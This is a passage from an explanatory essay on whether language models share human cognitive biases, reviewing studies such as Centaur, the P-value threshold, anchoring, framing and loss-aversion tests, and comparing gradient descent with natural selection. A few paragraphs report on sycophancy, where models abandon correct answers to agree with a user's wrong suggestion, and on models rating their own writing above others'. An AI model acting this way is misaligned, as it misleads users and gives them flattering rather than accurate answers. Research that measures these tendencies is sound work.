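An error of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 for the choice the person made, and an error of 0.58 to about 0.56. So Centaur predicted people better than the alternatives did, but its predictions were still quite uncertain. For logical reasoning, the probability was only about 0.19. Centaur could also see each participant's earlier choices, which helps because someone who has pressed the left button nine times may well press it again.

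Binz and colleagues then had Centaur do some of the experiments itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task that involved learning which of two options gave more points, it averaged about 54 points, close to the human average of about 53. It also explored the less familiar option about as much as people do.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) denies that any of this explains cognition. It compares Centaur with weather-forecasting networks, which pick up statistical regularities in huge datasets. Human choices in experiments have regularities too, so we should expect a model of this size to predict them whether or not it works like a mind. The paper describes practical uses as more promising, such as predicting how individuals will respond to a medical programme or a disaster.

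*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar underlying mechanisms. It recommends examining the training data carefully before interpreting a fine-tuned model's results, since the model may have learned the peculiarities of that data. For example, Psych-101 contains no experiments with exactly three options, but it does contain some with more than three, so the three-option test was less unfamiliar than it sounds.

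The original paper contains some answers to these objections. Memorising experiments wouldn't explain why Centaur did better than Llama on logical reasoning, or on six other kinds of experiment that were absent from Psych-101. Centaur also didn't predict all behaviour equally well. In a study of economic games, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of human responses but only 35 per cent of responses from an artificial player with matching statistics, and the people in the original study had shown the same pattern. Fine-tuning also made Centaur's internal states better at predicting brain activity, though it was not trained on any brain data. Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour a first step towards a theory of cognition, which is a weaker claim than calling it a theory.

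These answers are convincing on the charge of memorisation but less so on the doubt about mechanism. Regularities in human choice can carry over from one experiment to another, so a model could learn general facts about how people choose without choosing the way they do. The brain data don't settle the question of mechanism either, because CORnet-S also predicted neural activity well, yet its errors were those of an ordinary network.

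Centaur also gives little support to step 5, the claim that a system with human cognitive states will have human faults. If Centaur reproduces a human bias, the most direct explanation is that its developers trained it on millions of choices by people who had that bias. The same method could presumably fit the model to the choices of monkeys or sleep-deprived people.

Pylyshyn's idea of changing what people believe suggests a test of whether such a model uses the task instructions as people do. Suppose participants have been choosing between two slot machines to get the highest total, and then read that the lowest total now wins. People who understood the new rule would switch to the machine that pays less. In the magic-carpet and three-option tests, the aim stayed the same, so a model could have done well on both by continuing the pattern of earlier choices and rewards, with little use of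 the instructions. If a model kept predicting that people would choose the better-paying machine, that would be a good reason to think it had relied on that pattern in those tests.

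## Human judgement biases in language models

Suppose researchers run an experiment on people with terminal cancer. Every day, patients in Group A write about their blessings, and patients in Group B write about other people's misfortunes. Group A live for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, and Group B for 7.5 months. Which of these is the most accurate summary?

- On average, Group A lived longer.
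- On average, Group B lived longer.
- The two groups lived equally long.
- Nobody can tell which group lived longer.

The question also includes a P-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the data would be more surprising if the treatment made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its P-value is below 0.05. Blakeley McShane, David Gal and Adam Duhachek asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the question, sometimes with a P-value of 0.049 and sometimes with 0.051. According to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), the models nearly always chose the first summary at 0.049, but much less often at 0.051. Academic researchers had answered similarly in earlier studies.

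The two P-values provide practically the same evidence, and 8.2 is more than 7.5 in both cases. Someone who thinks the question is about cancer patients in general could defend the fourth answer, but they should then also give it when the P-value is 0.049. Changing the answer between the two P-values is a cognitive bias when judged by the norm of consistency.

Here people and models answered the same questions and made the same error. Many other tests of bias in language models have no human comparison group, and their results often seem to conflict.

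### Errors that appeared and then vanished

Early work found several human-like errors. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, reported that what an argument is about affects how models judge its logic, as it does with people. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, which makes it easy to overlook that the argument is invalid. (Cats need water too.)

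Other tests use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models began to make such intuitive errors as they grew larger, but that the errors disappeared in ChatGPT. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) puts GPT-4's accuracy in those tests at over 90 per cent.

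The improvement could mean that the models had become better at reasoning, or that they had learned the answers to famous puzzles. Avena and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by testing eight recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96 per cent accuracy on 50 ordinary probability exercises from a university textbook, but 59 per cent on 20 counterintuitive problems, most of which needed only elementary probability. The best model scored 84 per cent on the counterintuitive problems.

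The models solved almost all the classic paradoxes in their usual wording. When the researchers kept the structure of a problem but changed its story, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average. Some models recognised the original problem despite the new story, so performance might otherwise have fallen further.

One problem was a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door he knows has no car behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep that the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that has a sheep behind it, picking at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

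| Behind the contestant's door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 |

So the chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", the right answer to the familiar puzzle. Newcomers to the original puzzle usually think that switching makes no difference, so this isn't the classic human error. It's more like the mistake of a student who has memorised the solution to last year's exam.

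Avena and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. But the gap between 96 and 59 per cent doesn't establish that the models make human errors, because no people took the test. Some of the problems may have been harder. Avena and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi, who found that many of the wrong answers models gave to such tasks didn't match any human bias. Some contained calculation errors, and others had correct reasoning but a wrong final answer.

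### Beliefs and preferences

Economists distinguish mistaken beliefs from inconsistent preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families for both, using questions psychologists had written for people. Most of the main models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence of how models changed up to then than of how current models behave.

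One pair of preference questions comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, you receive $1,000 and must choose between a 50 per cent chance of another $1,000 and a certain $500. Most people take the certain $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and must choose between a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Most people take the gamble. Both questions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so a person who cared only about the final amount would choose the same way both times.

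On preference questions, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six as most people do, while the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so on three and the older Claude 2 on only one. On belief questions, larger and more advanced models were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

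Forecasting gave a similar result. The models saw a series of numbers in which each value depended partly on the one before:

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + random noise

If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 10, the best forecast for the next one is 5. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.8 will forecast 8, which overestimates how long a high value lasts. People tend to make this error, and so did the smaller models, but the larger ones came close to the true ρ. But when the models had to invest after looking at graphs of share prices, the larger ones were more like people than the smaller ones were in being influenced by how eye-catching a graph was.

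Familiarity with the test questions might explain part of this contrast. Textbooks give the correct answer to a probability puzzle, but when they discuss Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, they usually report what most people chose. A model that had learned from both kinds of discussion would look rational in its beliefs and human in its preferences. Bini and colleagues instead conjecture that larger models identify statistical truths better because they have more data and computing capacity, and that their preferences become more human partly through training on human feedback.

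### One human bias and one that ran backwards

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven later models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with an added detail that should make no difference. In a typical anchoring item from the same collection, the neutral version is a question about how much of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The other version begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent.

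The models answered each version ten times on a numbered scale, and the score was

s = k(average with the addition − average without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If an anchor moved the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, for example, the score would be 0.16.

| Bias | The usual pattern in people | Average score |
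|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An estimate stays close to a number they have just seen | +0.163 |
| Framing | Choices change when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 |
| Confirmation | They favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Escalation of commitment | They put more into a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.070 |
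| Availability | Events seem likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. All seven models also had negative averages for loss aversion, confirmation and escalation, but five items per bias are too few to generalise from, and results varied widely between the loss-aversion items.

A model with a bias as strong as the human one, but in the opposite direction, is just as sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter. But it doesn't have the human fault, and someone who used a list of human biases to predict its behaviour would get the direction wrong.

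Kraishan also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote no reasoning at the lowest setting and averaged about 620 tokens (fragments of text) at the highest. Its biases didn't shrink, and no other model's biases shrank reliably. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell slightly on all five items, by an average of 0.015, but this may have been chance.

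### Why the studies disagree

The errors disappeared in ChatGPT but returned in Avena and colleagues' problems. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. Recent models can solve the well-known versions and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

Differences in task also seem to explain most of the disagreement about whether reasoning helps. Avena and colleagues found that models generally did better on counterintuitive problems with step-by-step reasoning, whereas Kraishan found no benefit. Extra steps can correct a first guess on a probability problem because the model can calculate the answer. A budget allocation has no such answer, so a model could reason about the anchor for several paragraphs without finding anything to correct. The amount of reasoning may have mattered too. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens at every setting above zero, so Kraishan's results are little evidence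 of how longer reasoning would affect it.

It's harder to explain why Bini and colleagues found human-like preferences where Kraishan found reversed ones. They tested models from different years and used different questions. Simon Malberg and colleagues had earlier tested models on the collection that Kraishan drew on and found biases in the human direction, but they used older models, scored single responses and included many more items. Running Kraishan's 30 items on the 2024 models, with ten answers per item, would show whether the models had changed.

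*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about everyday reasoning, such as who is to blame for an accident. Larger and newer models matched human judgements more closely. This need not contradict Kraishan, because many of the questions have no correct answer, so the result fits the preference half of Bini and colleagues' pattern. Even the best model accounted for only 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers to text questions, while one half of the human participants accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half's. Models also varied much less than people when they answered the same question repeatedly.

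Some psychologists think models are more biased than people. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) say that models amplify human biases and that many biases get worse with each generation. Their article comments on other people's experiments and some of their own, and most of its examples concern social groups. (Lehr declares a stake in a company that works on reducing bias in machine learning.) In one study they cite, models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when the same content appeared in African American English instead of Standard American English, several models were more likely to give the speaker a low-status job, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death.

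That study is good evidence of a hidden bias, but the evidence that models amplify human bias is less clear. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that the stereotypes behind these decisions were more negative than any people willingly express today. But people often hide their prejudices, so a fairer comparison would give people the same indirect test. Kraishan's results count against extending the amplification claim to every human bias, because at least one bias he tested went in the opposite direction from the human one. They don't refute the claim itself, because his items weren't about social groups.

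### Three explanations

The most obvious explanation for human biases in language models is that the models imitate the text they learned from. If so, their errors should depend on what that text contains and reflect local conventions as well as universal habits of mind. Models that predict text better should sometimes be more biased, and giving a model more time to think might not reduce the bias.

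A second explanation is that models and people share certain limits. Resource-rational analysis, for example, treats some biases as a consequence of saving time and effort. On this account, these biases should become rarer as computation takes less time and effort, and should appear even in a model whose training text contains no examples of them.

The third explanation is fine-tuning on human approval. If so, biases that raters reward should appear or grow after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also overcorrect for a well-known bias if raters penalise answers that show it. Kraishan suggests overcorrection as a possible reason for the reversed scores but didn't test it.

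Language models' reliance on the 0.05 threshold is strong evidence for imitation. The threshold is a convention of scientific publishing, and no limit on memory or computation would make anyone reason differently about P-values of 0.049 and 0.051. McShane and his colleagues found that models mentioned "statistical significance" even when the question gave no P-value. Adding a warning from the American Statistical Association against such thresholds to the prompt didn't stop the models from changing their answers at 0.05. A newer ChatGPT model, designed to reason in steps, relied on the threshold even more than older models did.

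Social associations are another strong case. Long before ChatGPT, researchers built word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in large collections of text. These embeddings reproduced the implicit associations that psychologists had measured in people. They had not been trained for human approval, so ordinary text must have been enough to produce the associations.

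In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to trace the origins of a wider range of biases. They took two models that had finished their first stage of training, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. Across 32 biases, the resulting versions grouped more clearly by original model than by instructions. Silhouette scores measure how well items fit their groups on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by original model scored 0.104, while grouping by instructions scored 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

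A fine-tuned model's biases depend more on the original model than on the instructions used to tune it. But a score of 0.104 means the groups still overlapped a lot. The two original models also differed in design as well as training text, so the experiment can't show that the text was responsible.

Some of the biases barely appeared before fine-tuning. On tests of whether a believable conclusion makes people or models accept a valid argument, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 with its original fine-tuning, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues assume that the first stage of training leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. Another possibility is that a model that hasn't learned to answer questions does badly on any questionnaire, which would hide its biases. In either case, imitation of text alone doesn't explain why similar fine-tuning moved the two models in opposite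 directions.

The evidence for shared limits is weaker. If models anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, extra reasoning should remove most of the bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 had room for many extra reasoning steps, but its anchoring did not reliably fall. Its reasoning may not have consisted of adjustments, but in that case stopping too early didn't cause the anchoring. The counterintuitive probability problems fit the shared-limits explanation better, since models with step-by-step reasoning usually got more of them right.

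The evidence most relevant to training on approval concerns sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their problems and presented it as the user's opinion. Relative to each model's earlier score, accuracy fell by 11 per cent when they gave only the wrong answer, by 7 per cent when they added a faulty argument of their own, and by 34 per cent when they used a wrong answer and argument that another model had produced. All the models were affected, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

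A model that merely deferred to users should have deferred about equally in all three cases. The model-written arguments had a much larger effect, which suggests that plausibility also mattered, as it does with people. Approval training may therefore explain only part of the effect, but the experiment can't confirm this because it included no models without that training. Itzhak and colleagues' work can't confirm it either, because they fine-tuned on instructions and example answers rather than human ratings.

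### Copying a bias that carries a warning

A model might learn from a psychology paper that people overweight losses and that this is a mistake, and so avoid making it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B would do that.

The first two studies used two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, worth exactly the same. In the first study, the prompt gave examples of people's preferences, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which shows a real liking for Tenits. The models then made their own choices and tended to favour Tenits. In the second study, the prompt described people preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence of a liking for Tenits, since anyone who thinks the currencies equal would take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits by a similar margin. In both studies, they favoured Tenits less when doing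 so would cost them money.

The third study was about loss aversion, which psychologists measure with a number λ. If λ is 2, losing a dollar matters as much as gaining two. The models read about an invented experiment in which people either avoided lotteries with possible losses or sought them out, and then decided which lotteries to accept. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after it read about people who avoided these lotteries and about 0.93 after it read about people who sought them out. The number of participants in the experiment, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference, although the smaller sample is much less reliable.

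In the last study, the models read summaries of real scientific papers that treat loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after a summary that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after one that reported hardly any. When it read the full text of the paper reporting strong loss aversion instead of the summary, its λ still rose to 1.52. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

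The prompt behind this last result told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be read as an instruction to answer as the people in the paper would. That explanation is less plausible for the currency studies, which asked for the models' own preferences. All four studies tested copying from a prompt, so they make it more believable that models copy labelled biases from their training text, but they don't show it directly.

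### Looking for biases inside the models

If a bias has its own mechanism inside a network, researchers might be able to find that mechanism and switch it off. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mechanisms in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's internal values to predict which of two kinds of prompt it has received.

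The first probes were over 99 per cent accurate, but they were detecting an instruction to think carefully that appeared only in the unbiased prompts. In a second version, both prompts contained advice, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. The probes still averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy. But the two pieces of advice mean different things, so a probe could tell them apart whether or not the model went on to give a biased answer.

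The researchers then tried steering, which changes the internal values while the model is working:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the list of internal values at one layer of the network, v is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and α sets the strength of the change. Steering reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent, but random directions also reduced them. The learned directions did only 1.6 per cent better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. For the judgement biases, steering also lowered Qwen's scores on ordinary tests of ability by 19 percentage points.

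If subtracting almost any direction reduces a bias, the method may be disrupting the model's processing in general. The results are therefore little evidence that each bias has its own mechanism, let alone a human one.

### Errors peculiar to language models

Some language model errors come from training on text prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, recall their 2023 finding that several models did better when a task or its examples were more probable as text, even though probability shouldn't have mattered. For example, reversing the order of the words in a sentence takes the same steps whether the result is "the dog chased the cat" or "cat the chased dog the". A model that favours probable text is more likely to make a mistake on the second, while a person working word by word on paper has no particular reason to.

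OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, improved on its predecessors but had the same tendency. It did better on high-probability versions and used fewer tokens thinking about them. The closest later test, the disguised puzzles, changed how familiar a problem was without measuring the probability of the text. Models with step-by-step reasoning were again affected, but less so. People have a milder version of this fault, as when a proofreader sees the expected word instead of the one on the page. In models, it extends to mechanical tasks that a careful person could do without relying on expectations.

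The order of options also affects models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, three models picked the first option in survey questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. When they compared two items, their choice depended on the order in 30 to 66 per cent of cases. People are sensitive to order too, but the causes may differ. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review of the field, attributes some of these effects to causal masking, a design in which a model processes each fragment of text using only the fragments before it. The model therefore processes the first item without using the second, whereas a person can reread the first item after seeing the second.

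Models also rate their own writing above other models' when human judges consider the texts equally good. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. It might be another effect of probability rather than self-regard, because a model's own writing is, almost by definition, text to which the model assigns high probability.

### The best-supported human faults

The evidence is clearest for dependence on the 0.05 threshold, because researchers and models answered the same questions. There is also good evidence for the implicit social associations, from many models and several kinds of test. Both faults probably came from human text, so they are poor evidence for step 3 of the argument about AI, the claim that a system has human cognitive states. A word embedding has the same social associations, and hardly anyone would say that it thinks.

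All sixteen configurations that Avena and colleagues tested were susceptible to wrong suggestions. People are too, though no human group tried the same problems. Training on approval is a likely cause, along with whatever makes a bad argument persuasive to a model.

The evidence that language models show human-like framing effects and loss aversion is weaker than it was in 2024, because the later models Kraishan tested didn't show the human pattern. Models released after these tests may differ again.

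Anchoring is the best-supported of the classic biases in Kraishan's tests. All seven models showed it in the human direction, and longer reasoning didn't remove it. Its cause is the least certain. Models may have picked it up from human text, which contains plenty of anchored estimates, such as haggling that starts from an asking price. But a number in a question is also often a useful clue to the answer, so any system that learned from such questions might come to rely on it. A developer could test this by training a small model on artificial questions in which the numbers mentioned are usually informative, with no human estimates in the data. If the model still followed an irrelevant anchor, that would show a model can acquire this human fault without copying it from people.

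## How training differs from natural selection

Evolution gave people some of their faults, such as an appetite for more sugar than they need, and training gives language models many of theirs. If the two processes work in the same way, a trained model might well have the same kinds of faults. Step 7 of the argument about AI, that a system equivalent to a human mind could evolve as humans do, would also look more plausible.

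### Turing's child machine

The comparison is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In his 1950 paper, Turing guessed that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could do well in his test. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and then try another.

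Turing compared this search to evolution, matching the child machine's structure with hereditary material, changes to that structure with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped the search would be faster than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter could measure advantages more quickly than survival of the fittest does. The experimenter is also "not restricted to random mutations", and after tracing a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would help.

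In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the choice of a design, and adjusting a language model's parameters is part of the education that follows. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) similarly describes deep learning as two nested loops. In the outer loop, developers try out settings for the training process. In the inner loop, gradient descent adjusts the parameters under those settings until the error stops falling. The outer loop is close to what Turing meant by evolution. The paper calls both loops evolutionary, but this is more controversial for the inner loop, which produces nearly all of a model's knowledge.

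### Two ways of following a slope

Gradient descent repeats one update:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter increased. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)². The slope is then 2(w − 3), which is −6 when w is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the new value of w is

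0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

and the error falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08. The steps get shorter as w approaches 3, because the slope gets gentler.

A large network has billions of slopes, and backpropagation calculates them all in one backward pass from the error through the network. Developers usually estimate the error from a random sample of the training data at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes the parameters as moving down an error landscape and likens this landscape to a simple fitness landscape, the imaginary terrain on which biologists plot how well organisms with different traits survive and reproduce.

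Biologists have an equation for movement on that terrain too. It comes from the work of Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, and says that over one generation

change in mean trait = heritable variation × gradient of log mean fitness

or, in symbols, Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄.

If the trait is wing length in a population of birds, z̄ is the average wing length and mean fitness, W̄, is the average number of surviving offspring per bird. The gradient of the logarithm of W̄ is the proportion by which mean fitness would rise for each extra millimetre of average wing length. G measures how much of the variation in wing length passes from parents to chicks. If G is 4 square millimetres and an extra millimetre would raise mean fitness by about 5 per cent, the average wing length grows by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 millimetres in a generation.

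LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* explains that selection changes later generations only when the variation is heritable. If wing length depended only on how well a chick had eaten, G, the heritable variation in wing length, would be zero.

Darwin and the early naturalists already understood that selection acts on many characters at once (Lande 2022, *Theoretical Population Biology*). With several traits, G becomes a table that also records which traits vary together. Suppose the genes for longer wings also tend to lengthen the legs, and the table's entry for wings and legs is 2. The average leg then grows by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 millimetres, even if longer legs are no use. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, a parameter whose slope is zero doesn't change in that step.

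The two equations are alike in that both multiply a slope by a factor that determines how far to move. If we turn the error landscape upside down, training and selection both climb, and both can get stuck on a minor peak.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and fits natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and many other methods into one formula:

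Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or parameters, f is the push towards better performance, M rescales that push, b covers extras such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. M is the table of trait variation in natural selection and just the step size in plain gradient descent. But Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change", and it also covers Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in light of evidence. The formula is so general that it fits training whether or not anything in training reproduces.

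### Random mutations that follow the gradient

Random changes can replace the calculated ones, so that nobody has to calculate a slope. Suppose the one-parameter model starts again with w at 0, and each trial adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, keeping the change only if the error doesn't rise. Half the changes are in the right direction and are kept, so w moves towards 3 by an average of 0.05 per trial.

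Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that something similar holds for neural networks of any design. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter of a single network and accepts the whole set of changes with probability

min(1, e^(−β × increase in error))

It always accepts changes that reduce the error. It sometimes accepts harmful ones, but less often the more harm they do, and β sets how strict it is. If σ is the typical size of a mutation and σ is very small, the average movement per trial is

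−(βσ²/2) × gradient of the error

This is the gradient-descent update again, with step size βσ²/2. Individual runs also have random noise. If the procedure never accepts a harmful change, the average movement is still straight down the slope, but its length no longer depends on the slope's steepness.

They tested this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 parameters, individual runs wandered around the path that gradient descent took, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. For a network with 7,489 parameters, an average of 100 runs gave much the same result. With moderately large mutations, a network could still learn but took a different path from gradient descent, and with very large ones it wouldn't learn in any reasonable time.

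This shows that a process can follow a gradient without calculating one. But the procedure mutates one network and either keeps or undoes the change, which isn't natural selection in the usual sense, so it doesn't show that gradient descent is natural selection. Whitelam and colleagues point out that they didn't need a population, and that more elaborate schemes, such as populations of networks that share information, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

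Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, complains that the acceptance rule comes from physics, where β is the reciprocal of a temperature, so biologists learn little from the result. Grimmer starts instead from a population of asexual organisms whose mutations are blind and whose fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. If we follow the average of a small enough group within that population, it climbs the fitness gradient, and the group's own variation acts as the step size. For the bookkeeping to be right, each step also needs random noise of a particular size, which is roughly

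noise variance = mutation variance − change in the group's variance

Grimmer argues that stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution once this noise is added. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, would also need a change to its momentum term.

If the proof is right, biologists have a fast new way to simulate evolution. But the parameters in such a simulation stand for the average of a group of organisms, whereas in ordinary training they describe a single network, and developers don't add the noise that the simulation uses. So the result is more informative about what gradient descent can represent than about what happens when someone trains a chatbot.

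### How much a direction is worth

Whitelam and colleagues' random changes reach the same place as gradient descent on average, but at very different cost. Picture a mutation as an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction in a space with n dimensions, one for each parameter. The squares of its n components add up to 1, so the average square is 1/n. Its component along any given direction, including the direction of the gradient, is therefore typically about

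1/√n

In a network with 10,000 parameters, a random step usually goes about 1 per cent as far up or down the slope as a gradient step of the same length, because almost all of its movement is sideways. It is also as likely to go up as down. With 70 billion parameters, like the Llama model behind Centaur, the figure is about 0.0004 per cent.

Training with gradients also gets more information from each trial than natural selection does. Turing noticed that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments gives the pupil at most one bit of information with each. A child who had to learn a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Accepting or rejecting a mutation likewise gives only one yes or no about 10,000 changes made together, while the gradient gives a separate figure for each change.

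Running many trials can make up for some of this. Averaging 10,000 random directions, with more weight on those that helped more, gives a direction whose alignment with the gradient is about 0.7. Evolution runs trials like this in parallel, in every member of a species. Whitelam and colleagues cite work in which evolutionary methods competed well with gradient-based ones on hard reinforcement learning problems. But backpropagation finds all 10,000 slopes with roughly as much computation as a few trials.

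When biologists call mutation undirected, they mean that a mutation doesn't become more likely because the organism needs it. Mutations still aren't all equally likely, since some parts of a genome mutate more than others and a species can vary more easily in some directions than in others. Gradient descent makes changes according to whether they would help, so Turing's hope that machines could escape random mutation came true in the part of the process that he had compared to schooling.

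### One network or a population

Grimmer uses a maze to show how a population can reach higher fitness even when small changes bring no advantage. In the example, two traits determine an animal's fitness, and a map of their possible combinations looks like a maze. Fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, the walls are fatal, and the only exit leads to higher fitness. The population starts in a far corner. Mutations spread its descendants along the corridors. Those that land in a wall die, but some eventually reach the exit.

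Plain gradient descent would never leave the corner, because the floor is flat and a slope of zero produces no update. Noise from sampling the training data doesn't help in this case, because the floor is flat for every sample. The population gets out because it has many members in different places and can continue after losing some of them.

A population can also contain several solutions at once. The beetles in the earlier example could be half brown and half green for generations if colour stopped affecting which ones the birds ate, and no beetle would have the average colour. An ordinary training run has only one set of parameters at a time. Each step overwrites the previous set, so the old version doesn't compete with the new one.

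Frank sees something like a population even in the training of a single network. Stochastic gradient descent averages the slopes from a batch of examples, much as a biologist might average over a sample of organisms, and Adam's record of earlier steps acts as a kind of population spread over time. Both comparisons help explain why the methods work. But the slopes in a batch all belong to the same network. In natural selection, some variants become more common at the expense of others, which can't happen here because there are no rival networks.

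### Who sets the standard

The people who train a network decide what counts as an error. For a language model, the error is usually giving a low probability to the fragment of text that came next. In natural selection, nobody decides what counts as fitness. An organism is fit if it tends to leave descendants, whatever the reason.

This means that evolution can only use designs that work at every stage. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates this with a word game in which a player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. If every step has to be a real word, the player might go through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. If any string of letters is allowed, the player can take a shorter route through TEAD, TAAD and TAID without having to think. Evolution is under the stricter rule, because an ancestor that couldn't live would have ended the line.

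Arthur also works out how much such a restriction can slow a search. The example is a lock with 23 letter wheels. At each step, wheels showing the right letter stay put and the rest spin at random. Spelling a given 23-letter phrase this way takes about 97 steps on average. If a letter stays put only when every letter to its left is also right, it takes about 576. A half-trained network has more freedom than an ancestor because it can produce gibberish for much of its training and still improve, as long as its error has a downward slope to follow.

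In evolution, the standard for success can also change as the population changes. When males are rare in a species, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents of sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become common and the advantage disappears. Because selection has no fixed target in such cases, *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* limits its gradient description of selection to cases where fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. In text prediction, the error for a given set of parameters and text doesn't depend on what other networks exist. Developers do change the standard for fine-tuning, but they do so deliberately.

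These differences matter most for motives. An animal that felt no hunger, no fear of falling or no interest in sex would have left few descendants. Text-prediction error doesn't measure whether the network keeps itself running. A model could still acquire goals that its developers didn't choose, but we can't infer that it has human goals just because it was optimised.

### Genes don't list connections

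Gradient descent changes a network's connections directly. Natural selection changes which genes are common, and genes affect the brain's connections only through how the brain grows. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019).

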